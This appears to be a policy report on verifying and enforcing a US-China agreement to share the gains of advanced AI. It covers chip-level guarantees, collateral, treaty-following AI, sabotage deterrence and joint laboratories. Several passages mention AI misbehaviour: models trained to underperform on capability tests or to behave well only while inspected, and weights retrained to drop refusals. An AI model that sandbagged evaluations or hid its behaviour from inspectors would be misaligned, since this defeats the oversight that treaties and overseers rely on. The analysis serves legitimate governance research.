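| 3 years | 46 | 370 |

Starting with a larger project would not help for long. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 after about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or 25 months at the threefold rate.

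Some frontier models may already be near the limit. Kaplan writes that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates are typically too high. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of the models used far fewer operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months.

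This calculation leaves out some difficulties a hidden project would face. Developers run many experiments before a final training run, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The project would also have to learn or rediscover the new methods. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a small site might not get the full sixfold gain. If it got only a fourfold gain, it would need 2,500 chips after a year, which is still well below what satellites can reliably detect.

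The danger of a secret model also depends on what the agreement allows. If both countries keep advancing in the open, a secret copy of today's best model will be out of date in a year and may not threaten anyone. But if they have agreed to stop at today's level, the same copy could start a decisive lead. Its owner would still need many more chips to run it at scale, and might get them by expelling the inspectors from its own declared data centres. The other side would see the expulsion at once, but would not have seen the months of preparation before it.

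Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't stop people from reaching a particular level of AI forever. They suggest using it to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences for when similar systems become cheap to build. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production, and perhaps also the large experiments that lead to better algorithms.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses small sites by banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, while 80 could reach it in one. Satellites could not detect 80 chips, so enforcing this rule depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips are. The roughly one million chips that remain unaccounted for would be enough for about 12,500 such training runs a year. Most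 of them probably belong to ordinary businesses, but the parties would have to find them before they could rely on the limit.

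## Could chips, collateral or AI systems enforce the terms?

Inspectors who find a breach still need a way to stop or punish the violator, and a state that is far ahead may ignore them. Several proposals would therefore build enforcement into things the leading state depends on, though none could restrain a superpower today. Its chips could stop working if it broke the rules, it could lose property it had placed abroad, or its own AI could refuse to help. Some of these would be foreclosure guarantees, which take away the means to abuse power.

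### A guard inside every chip

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a rule built into AI chips or their casing that limits or reports what the chips do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an ambitious version that would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof casing with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record the work, encrypt the results and block anything that broke a rule. Processors in different machines could pool their records to prove, for example, that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount.

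If someone tried to open the casing that protects the processor, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys that the device uses to sign its reports. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses throughout the AI chip, so that a thief could not use it.

Both countries would have to trust the device, and each would suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards. They suggest putting two guarantee processors in every device, one from each side, and locking the device if the two disagree. A secret flaw in one processor would then not be enough to get around the rules. The casing is harder to trust, because engineers can't check physical defences as rigorously as software.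 Each side might make the casings for the other's chips, or they might put one casing inside another.

A factory could also add flaws during production, so Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 devices had the same flaw, a sample of that size would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 flawed devices, but only 1% with ten. Inspectors would therefore probably catch a plan to train a large model on thousands of flawed devices, but would probably miss a spy who needed only one to copy a finished model.

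### Who could change the rules?

AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, so the parties would need to update them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each guarantee processor should require new firmware (its built-in software) at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the AI chip if the update doesn't arrive. The processor would accept an update only if all the parties, or a large majority of them, had signed it cryptographically.

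This would help with the type shift problem, since a new president who disliked the agreement could not cancel the rules on chips already in use. A country that can make its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be slow enough for others to react, but that depends on how fast the country adds chips. If its stock doubled in a year and all the new chips were unrestricted, the rules would cover only half its chips by the end of that year.

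Requiring every party's signature also gives each party a veto. If the chips stopped working without a signed update, either country could shut down AI in both by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest always allowing some basic uses, such as work on small groups of chips or with models that the parties have already approved.

A flaw in the devices would be more dangerous. If one country secretly found a way to disable the rules on most of its chips, it could refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw, leaving it the only country free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie accept that even the possibility of this could lead important states to reject binding rules.

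### Could chips keep two countries in balance?

Aarne and Petrie discuss several limits that could stop one country from getting too far ahead. The next table gives five of them.

| What the parties would control | What the chips would do | What could still upset the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Block runs above a limit | Better algorithms, which the side with more chips may find sooner |
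| Each country's total compute | Nothing special, since tracking chip production would be enough | Better algorithms |
| Abilities of new models | Test models and block those that score too high | Models trained to do badly on the tests, or one side running many more copies |
| Access to the best models | Run a rival's model without revealing it | A better model that its owner has not shared |
| Permission to use chips | Stop unless both sides renew a licence | Threats to withhold the licence in unrelated disputes |

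Hardware could make shared access much more secure than an ordinary subscription. A developer could send an encrypted copy of its model to sealed chips in the other country. The other country could use the copy in private, and the developer could not take it back. The developer would know that nobody could copy the model or remove its safeguards. But this would guarantee access only to models already sent. Chips could in principle block a new model from running until its owner had shared it, though this would probably require a trusted third party to hold the copy.

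Licences come closest to enforcement. If the United States broke the agreement, China could refuse to renew the licences for American chips, and the chips would stop working when their current licences expired. With three-month licences, however, the United States might have almost three months to act first. If progress were ten times faster than its historical pace, that would be enough time for about two and a half years' worth. Weekly licences would leave a violator much less time, but would also let each government threaten the other's economy every week.

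The leader would probably prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, a promise that its AI will not threaten other states' security, because it could then keep most of its economic lead. It might promise not to develop technology that could defeat their nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a weaker state. Checking the promise could eventually require monitoring the leader's entire research system, and by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the weaker state would have little bargaining power left. It might do better to demand a balance of power while it still had leverage.

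### When would breaking the rules still pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to test whether such an agreement would last. Two blocs can keep the agreement, which preserves the present balance and avoids disaster, or they can race and risk a catastrophe for both. They find that the agreement could hold if winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance, the first bloc to break it has at most a 75% chance of winning, and a race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.

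A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth v, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability r, and the violator otherwise wins with probability q, breaking the agreement is worth (1 − r)qv. Keeping it is at least as good when r is at least 1 − 1/(qv). If q is 75% and v is 1.5, the risk of catastrophe must be at least 11%.

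In Forethought's example, a cautious government values taking everything about 1.08 times as much as an equal split, and a risk-neutral one values it twice as much. The table shows the risk of catastrophe needed to deter each one.

| Violator's chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe | Cautious government (v = 1.08) | Aarne and Petrie's case (v = 1.5) | Risk-neutral government (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
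| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 0% | 26% | 44% |
| 100% | 7.5% | 33% | 50% |

A government with a decisive strategic advantage would be in the bottom row. It might also think it had already survived the most dangerous part of the race, in which case fear of catastrophe would do little to restrain it. The agreement is therefore most likely to last if it stops either side from gaining such an advantage.

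Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on verification alone would probably limit a cheater's head start better than rules locked into chips. If one side cheated, the other could respond immediately by dropping the limits on its own chips. Under locked rules, a side that had secretly prepared a way around them would stay ahead for longer, because the other side's chips would still be restricted.

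They make an exception for cases where even a brief violation could be decisive, though in 2025 they doubted that anyone could win within the hours it would take to notice. But verification today could easily take months to reveal a hidden project, which makes locked rules look better than their comparison suggests.

### What exists in late 2026

The full system does not exist. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it could take several years to develop strong enough casings and good enough verification software, and Patell and Guest repeated that estimate in February 2026. Some parts are available, including confidential computing and open-source designs for security chips. Early versions could use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras for protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne,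 2025) covers new chip designs and changes to existing ones, including retrofitted hardware and new firmware.

Petrie and colleagues hoped that American export rules would create demand for this technology. The rules, issued in January 2025, would have required tight security at some foreign data centres. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind them.

Congress is close to requiring something much simpler. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make companies check whether exported AI chips had gone somewhere they weren't allowed. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

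By July, the act's supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) confirms that the defence bill before Congress includes language from the act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure is likely to become law.

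The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose among several, such as audits or signals that reveal a chip's rough location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler with enough warning could move the evidence before the auditors arrived. The bill also falls well short of enforcement, because a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area.

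The location checks are probably feasible. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have used signal delays to demonstrate location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March, but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

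This technology could later support a treaty, but Congress wants it to preserve an American lead. The act covers only exported chips, so it would give China no information about chips inside the United States. Another measure in the same package, meant for the same purpose, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### Collateral that the winner would lose

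A state could also place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke the agreement. Patell and Guest see three difficulties: when to return the assets, how much to pledge, and how to stop the owner from taking them back by force.

If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest's best answer is to pledge something the owner can keep using. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely to train and run models. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Alternatively, the third party could keep the assets until a set time after the United States had reached some level of AI, which would give its rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

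The size of the deposit is hard to set because a sum that seems huge today could be trivial to a country with advanced AI. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or pledging things that AI can't make more abundant, such as historical artefacts. But a government probably wouldn't give up world domination to recover artefacts. Chips are more promising, because if a country always keeps a fixed share of its chips abroad, the deposit grows with its AI capacity.

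In Forethought's example, the winner gets 10,000 units minus whatever it guarantees to the loser. If a breach were certain to succeed but the winner would still lose its collateral, the collateral would have to be worth as much as the loser's share to deter the breach.

| Units guaranteed to the loser | Units the winner keeps | Share of the winner's assets it must pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
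| 1,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% |

No country would put all its assets under foreign control, so collateral alone can't enforce an equal split. But a country might conceivably keep a ninth of its assets abroad, enough to protect a guarantee of 1,000 units. That guarantee would give a cautious government 87% of the benefit of an equal split.

These figures assume that the winner can't recover its collateral. A country powerful enough to dominate its rival might also be able to overrun the host. If the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, the violator would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. If it had a 90% chance of success against each and the two outcomes were independent, it would have an 81% chance of succeeding against both. Spreading the chips among several countries would reduce its chance of success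 further.

The host would also have to be honest. If it was friendly to the rival, it might copy the models running on the chips, or seize the chips even though the owner had not breached the terms. The owner could weaken the arrangement by building enough chips at home to manage without the ones abroad. The treaty would therefore have to limit domestic chips, and inspectors would have to find any hidden ones.

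### Defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest discuss two other devices, both more speculative. Active shields, an idea they take from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and the rival knew that nobody could remove the restriction. They would also have to be hard to fool, since their owner might fake an attack to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Each side would have a motive to propose detection criteria that it secretly knew how to trick.

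A simpler restriction would be easier to check. For example, a missile could disable itself if it entered the rival's airspace, which would require only a way to determine its location. Many nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that block unauthorised use, but these restrain individual officers, not the government that owns the weapons.

The other device would automatically damage the violator's own assets. It might cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected that their owner had launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar rule. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany invoked the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A switch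 on a power cable would not depend on other governments' cooperation, but a false alarm could do enormous damage. The larger the penalty, the more certain the owner would need to be that an enemy couldn't trigger the switch.

### AI that follows laws and treaties

If AI does most of a country's work, AI systems bound by rules could restrain leaders as soldiers and officials do today. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in government and other sensitive settings should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an order that broke core parts of constitutional or criminal law. Today's models can read laws, so developers could train them to comply with the text. Earlier proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into computer code.

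Law-following AI could help prevent a coup, but it would be less useful to a foreign rival, because a government can change its own laws. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to international agreements, which one party can't rewrite alone. Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea, in which the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specifications of its AI systems, based on promises it has already made in the UN Charter.

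States can usually withdraw from a treaty, however. After the United States gave six months' notice of its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001, an AI that faithfully followed the treaty could have helped to build missile defences as soon as the notice period ended. A treaty meant to restrain the winner of an AI race would need to make withdrawal very slow, or allow it only with the other side's consent. The parties would also have to agree on how the AI should interpret the text. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", and a government could train its AI to accept similar arguments. To reduce this risk, both sides could agree on test cases and the right answers before they sign, and then test every new model on them.

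Forethought goes further and considers AI that would enforce a deal against the party that built it. A government could put AI in control of systems that would damage its own side if it broke the terms, so that a breach would leave it worse off. It could also have AI retaliate against the other side's violations. Human leaders might hesitate, because retaliation can harm their own side and can't undo a breach, and a violator could count on that hesitation. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to allow nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed its leaders. Forethought expects AI to be much less crude and able to match its response to the size of the violation.

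### What the rival would have to believe

Treaty-following AI would protect a rival only if the AI obeyed its specification. Developers can't yet ensure this, and users still get models to do things that developers tried to prevent. According to Patell and Guest, some experts expect this weakness to remain unless developers make a focused effort to fix it, and it could outlast large gains in AI's general abilities. The government that owned the AI might itself want to get around the rule, and could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded.

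Even a model that perfectly obeyed a rule against designing weapons might invent a material or an engine that engineers later used in a weapon. A rule broad enough to prevent this might also block a lot of useful science.

The rival would also have to confirm that the model obeyed. Its inspectors would need to test the model without learning how to copy it, and to make sure that the owner hadn't trained it to behave well only during tests. If the AI was supposed to punish its own government, they would also have to check that it would do so. Forethought recognises that this moves the verification problem without solving it.

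Treaty-following AI can enforce an agreement only if no unrestricted copy of the model exists. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A government could show inspectors an obedient model while using an altered copy elsewhere. Guarantee processors could help if they ran only models that both sides had approved, but a hidden data centre with ordinary chips would avoid this restriction. Treaty-following AI therefore can't replace reliable control of chips.

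Finally, every successor would have to inherit the rule. AI already helps to build new AI, so a system that refused to break the treaty might still help to build one that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each system should work only on successors that carry the same guarantee. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing the rule on correctly, the rule would have an 82% chance of surviving 20 generations. At 95%, that chance would fall to 36%. Developers would also find it hard to correct a mistake in a system designed to resist changes to its rules.

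Suppose the rival gives each of these four conditions an independent 90% chance of holding. It should then put the chance that the system works at about 66%. In Forethought's example, a cautious government would need that chance to be above 54% to stop racing and rely on the other side's promise, so 66% would be just enough. At 85% per condition, the overall chance would be 52%, and the government would do better to race. A risk-neutral government would refuse in both cases.

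### Could AI make an agreement last?

If developers could meet these conditions, an agreement might last far longer than any treaty has. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI could keep an institution faithful to its original goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds and disagree about what the founders meant. With advanced AI, an institution could store an exact description of its goals in many places and use error correction to repair any damage. It could also keep copies of the original AI systems and consult them when new questions arose, which would prevent a gradual change in interpretation.

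That would solve the type shift problem, because a change of leaders would not affect the AI enforcing the agreement. But Finnveden and colleagues assume that developers can make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, and that the world's main powers give the institution enough force to defend itself. They show how an agreement could last once rivals had handed over that much power, but the rivals would still have to be willing to hand it over.

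### The tools may arrive too late

The strongest enforcement tools may become available only when somebody already has the power they are meant to restrain. If engineers started building a full guarantee system today and took three years, they would finish at the end of 2029. By Lifland and colleagues' forecast, AI could replace human researchers at least two years before that. Reliable treaty-following AI may itself require very advanced AI, and the first country to develop such AI would have the least reason to accept limits on it.

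Advanced AI could also speed up work on verification. Petrie and colleagues imagine using AI to write the verification software, with at least as much compute going to other AI systems that check it for mistakes. This would be safe for both parties only if they had similarly capable AI. Otherwise the party with the stronger AI could find flaws that its rival would miss, and exploit them later.

Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that a major resource-sharing deal is possible. But it acknowledges that enforcement tools would be largely untested at the time of an early deal, and that officials might find them too strange to trust.

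An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on what governments already know how to do, such as inspecting data centres and keeping chips abroad. The parties could agree to install stronger devices once both had tested them. The leader would have more reason to refuse by then, so the agreement should require it to forfeit the chips it keeps abroad if it refuses.

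## Who would enforce an agreement between the United States and China?

No court can make the United States or China share power. The UN Security Council can authorise force against a country that threatens international peace, but either country can veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the two countries. It could probably make a third country comply, but if one leader broke the rules, the remaining coalition would consist mainly of the other leader. The response to a breach would have to come from the rival, a project the two countries ran together, or a body they had created for the purpose.

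### Growing at the same pace

Under Forethought's plan, the two countries would grow at the same pace and retaliate for small breaches. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, both are patient, and no single breach can be decisive.

If the two countries start out equal and one then grows 10% a month faster than the other, it will be about 1.8 times as strong after six months and 3.1 times as strong after twelve. The table shows how long a violator would need to reach various leads.

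| Extra growth per month | Months until 1.5 times as strong | Months until twice as strong | Months until three times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 | 14.2 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. If a twofold lead is enough, the injured side has about seven months at the 10% rate to notice the breach, settle any argument about it and respond.

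The other country also has to do more than match the violator's growth rate. If it waits six months and then grows equally fast, the violator stays 1.8 times as strong. The agreement could require the violator to stop growing until the other country catches up. If both normally grow 5% a month, that would take almost a year, and the violator would have to accept this penalty while it was stronger.

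*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) considers a hypothetical group of AI developers who share their models and audit one another. An audit catches 80% of violations, and a violator automatically loses access to the shared models within 72 hours of a confirmed breach. Young argues that cooperation can last under these rules. But the proof relies on a theorem about games in which every player sees every move, so it does not settle what happens when audits miss a violation.

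The repeated game with yearly payoffs of 3 for cooperating, 5 for cheating and 1 after a breakdown gives a rough estimate of how much audits help. If a cheat keeps receiving 5 until caught, and inspectors catch it with probability p each year, a party does at least as well by cooperating when it values a unit next year at 1/(1 + p) or more of a unit this year. That threshold is 0.56 with an 80% effective audit every year and 0.93 if the audit takes place only one year in ten, so frequent audits matter a great deal. But this game, like Young's model, leaves out the possibility that a cheat wins outright before anyone can punish it.

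The United States and China have used retaliation to restrain each other in trade. By mid-April 2025, American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145%, and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. A month later, each side cut its rate by 115 percentage points. Tariffs suit such bargaining because everyone can see them, they hurt quickly and a government can cancel them quickly. A secret AI project is harder to detect, and the lead it produces may be impossible to reverse.

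### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each power would watch the other's AI projects and threaten to disable any that could lead to domination. A country might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as missile strikes on data centres. It would strike before its rival's project succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack.

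*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states could already do this. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. A country loses its AI project whether it gives in or suffers a successful attack, so it may as well keep going. Suppose winning is worth 100 units more than stopping. If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, it deters the country only if it also does at least 25 units of damage beyond the loss of the project. If the chance is 50%, the extra damage must be at least 100 units. Attacks that do so much extra damage are also more likely to start a war.

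Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a country that raced anyway. That country would have to spend money protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also expect governments to prefer inspections to a contest of spying and sabotage. This part of the proposal would help a power-sharing agreement most, because a country that fears a mistaken attack has a reason to let inspectors in.

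MAIM also needs a line that rivals must not cross, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing it at fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis objects that AI could go from that point to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. An older proposal to bomb data centres that broke a treaty had the same weakness because, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains, it assumed that governments could recognise dangerous progress and stop it in time.

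The line has become harder to draw since 2025, because AI is taking over research gradually and no obvious event will mark the day when it does all of it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter, just as American threats deter cyberattacks on the power grid. But AI companies automate a little more of their research every month as part of their ordinary business, so crossing the line would be harder to recognize than an attack on a power grid.

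Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) how spies could misjudge a rival's progress. Spies who counted chips would miss a better algorithm, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than American ones. American officials could also mistake a stockpile of chips for an attempt to pull ahead when China only wanted to expand its cloud computing. Even fairly good spies would raise many false alarms. If there were a 2% chance each year that a rival was about to pull far ahead, and spies noticed 90% of real attempts but also raised an alarm in 10% of the other years, about five alarms in six would be false.

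Governments have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear project and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Neither case involved one nuclear superpower attacking another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and that it would probably be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. Wildeford is also sceptical of MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart.

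Other RAND researchers propose making AI harder to sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. It would help the victim of a breach survive, but it would also help the violator survive the response.

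Sabotage could at most keep two countries roughly level. It could not collect the loser's half from a country that had already won.

### Building advanced AI together

If the two countries developed advanced AI together, neither would have to hand over a share later. Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that both governments back a single laboratory, which would be the best in the world. They had already argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that Chinese progress made cooperation the rational choice for the United States.

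Either partner could still copy the joint model and leave, but its prospects would depend on how many chips it had. Suppose the United States has 80 units of computing capacity and China has 20. If each contributes half, the laboratory has 50 units, but the United States keeps 40 at home, enough for a serious rival project. If each contributes 90%, the laboratory has 90 units and the United States keeps only 8.

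But the location of the laboratory's chips also matters. If each country's contribution stays on its own soil, a split would return the United States to 80 units and China to 20, and both would have the same model. If the partners instead put half of the laboratory's 90 units in each country, a split would leave the United States with 53 units and China with 47. That would require Washington to send China a large number of advanced chips, which American export controls are meant to prevent.

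The two countries could also merge other functions so that each came to depend on the other. Forethought's example is the European Union, whose members combined their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make conflict less thinkable. Such dependence can survive very bad relations. On the International Space Station, the Russian section provides most of the propulsion and the American section most of the electricity, and the two countries kept operating the station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

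This kind of dependence lasts only while neither side can replace what the other supplies. Advanced AI could help a country make its own substitutes much faster, so the restraint might disappear when it was most needed. China and the United States would also start with very little cooperation. For example, since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval.

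### An enforcer that neither side controls

Forethought also considers a military force that the two countries would build together. AI systems would command it, and they could act only to enforce the agreement and keep order.

Such a force would not have to be stronger than either country. Suppose each country has 100 units of military strength and the joint force has 80. If one country broke the agreement, the joint force and the other country would have 180 units together, enough to match a violator that had grown from 100 to 180. The joint force could not defeat either country alone. But if one country secretly gained control of it, that country would have 180 units against its rival's 100.

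Forethought accepts that control of such a force has always been too valuable a prize for this to work. It argues that AI could change this, because the two sides could together design the AI systems that command the force, and make those systems' motives easy to check and hard to alter. That depends on solving the same problems that stand in the way of treaty-following AI.

People would still have to decide where to base the force, who repairs it and who may change its orders. If both governments must consent to every change, either can block an urgent repair. If other countries have the deciding votes, the two powers will compete to influence them. A similar dispute helped defeat the 1946 American plan for an international atomic energy authority. The United States wanted no country to be able to veto the punishment of violators, but the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto because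 it expected other countries to outvote it.

Countries that supply the chip industry could act as weaker enforcers. Taiwan could refuse to make chips for a country that broke the agreement, and the Netherlands could stop selling that country the machines for printing them. But Taiwan relies on American military support and the Netherlands belongs to NATO, so both could punish China much more easily than the United States. China would probably not accept them as neutral.

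### Why an expiry date can restart a race

A more modest agreement could come in stages. The first might cover only resources that either side could use within 20 years, as Forethought suggests, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. Each government would then lose less if its aims changed or if it had relied on AI advice it did not fully understand. The original Antarctic Treaty allowed a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign.

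A fixed end date can cause cooperation to break down early. Suppose both sides in the repeated game know that cooperation will end after year ten. A party that cheats in year ten gains 2 units and cannot be punished in a later year. Both sides can therefore expect cheating in year ten, which removes the reason to cooperate in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments may not think that far ahead, but they would have reason to prepare for a race well before the deadline.

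An agreement can be easier to sustain when the parties don't know when it will end. Suppose it has a 60% chance each year of continuing into the next, and breaches are always caught. A party that values next year's units at 90% of this year's gives next year's cooperation a weight of 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), just above the 0.5 it needs to keep cooperating. So an agreement that would last two and a half years on average could hold, even though one certain to end after ten years could unravel.

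The parties would also race for a better position in the next negotiation. Suppose that, in Forethought's model, an equal split expires when one country has a 90% chance of winning. If the two then divide the surplus equally, that country would get 6,989 units instead of 5,000. Each side can see years in advance how much it would gain by being ahead when the split expires.

To avoid this, the old terms could stay in force until both sides accepted new ones. Or the parties could extend a five-year agreement by one year every year, so that a refusal to renew would give four years' warning. Last-minute renewal is safer for trade agreements. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to maintain a trade truce due to expire in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If the truce had lapsed, either country could have lowered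 tariffs again later.

### A convention at the start of an intelligence explosion

In 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that governments agree in advance on when to negotiate and leave most of the terms until then. Experts would define a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, using AI tests, investment and economic data as guides. A panel would decide when AI had crossed it. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point and hold a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused, let others verify the pause, and did not steal AI models or take other aggressive steps.

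The treaties would cover limits on AI, new weapons, resources in space and ways to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill wants the threshold to come early enough that other countries' threats still have force, but late enough that politicians take the danger seriously and AI can help them negotiate. The convention could extend the pause if it needed more time. He expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions, so that the plan would be acceptable in Washington.

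MacAskill argues that a leader more than a month ahead could pause without losing its lead, and would face less risk of theft or attack. A month-long American pause could shrink the 93-day lag of China's best open-weight model by about a third if China kept working, but the lag would stay the same if both countries paused. If AI were advancing at ten times its historical pace, a country that paused alone for a month would give up the equivalent of ten months of progress at the historical pace.

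A president could make this promise today and break it when the panel announced that the threshold had been reached. The promise would be more credible if Congress wrote the pause into law and made it begin automatically, so that a president who wanted to avoid it would need new legislation. The panel should include Chinese experts, and no single government should be able to dismiss its members. Otherwise, the leading country could delay the announcement until it had the lead it wanted.

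Inspectors would also have to make sure that finished models did not continue the research during the pause. The two countries could first test the arrangement with a pause of a day or two. They would lose little by doing so, and would learn whether inspectors could confirm the pause.

MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to continue frontier work unless the United States kept to the plan. This would put pressure on the government today. But at the threshold, AI is starting to replace those researchers, so their refusal would already be less effective.

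He also addresses the objection that the United States might soon be strong enough to ignore the convention's decisions. He replies that it might comply anyway, or that the treaties could include ways to keep them enforceable, such as requiring joint development of later AI. Joint development is the stronger answer, because it would change who held power before the United States was tempted to ignore the convention.

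By the time of the convention, however, everyone may know which country is ahead, and that country would have less reason to share power. To reduce this problem, the two governments could sign a modest guarantee now, to take effect if the convention failed.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The current talks are far from any of these arrangements. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments announced new bodies to manage trade. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* suggests that these left out the hardest subjects, including AI and advanced chips. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI between the two governments under the Trump administration.

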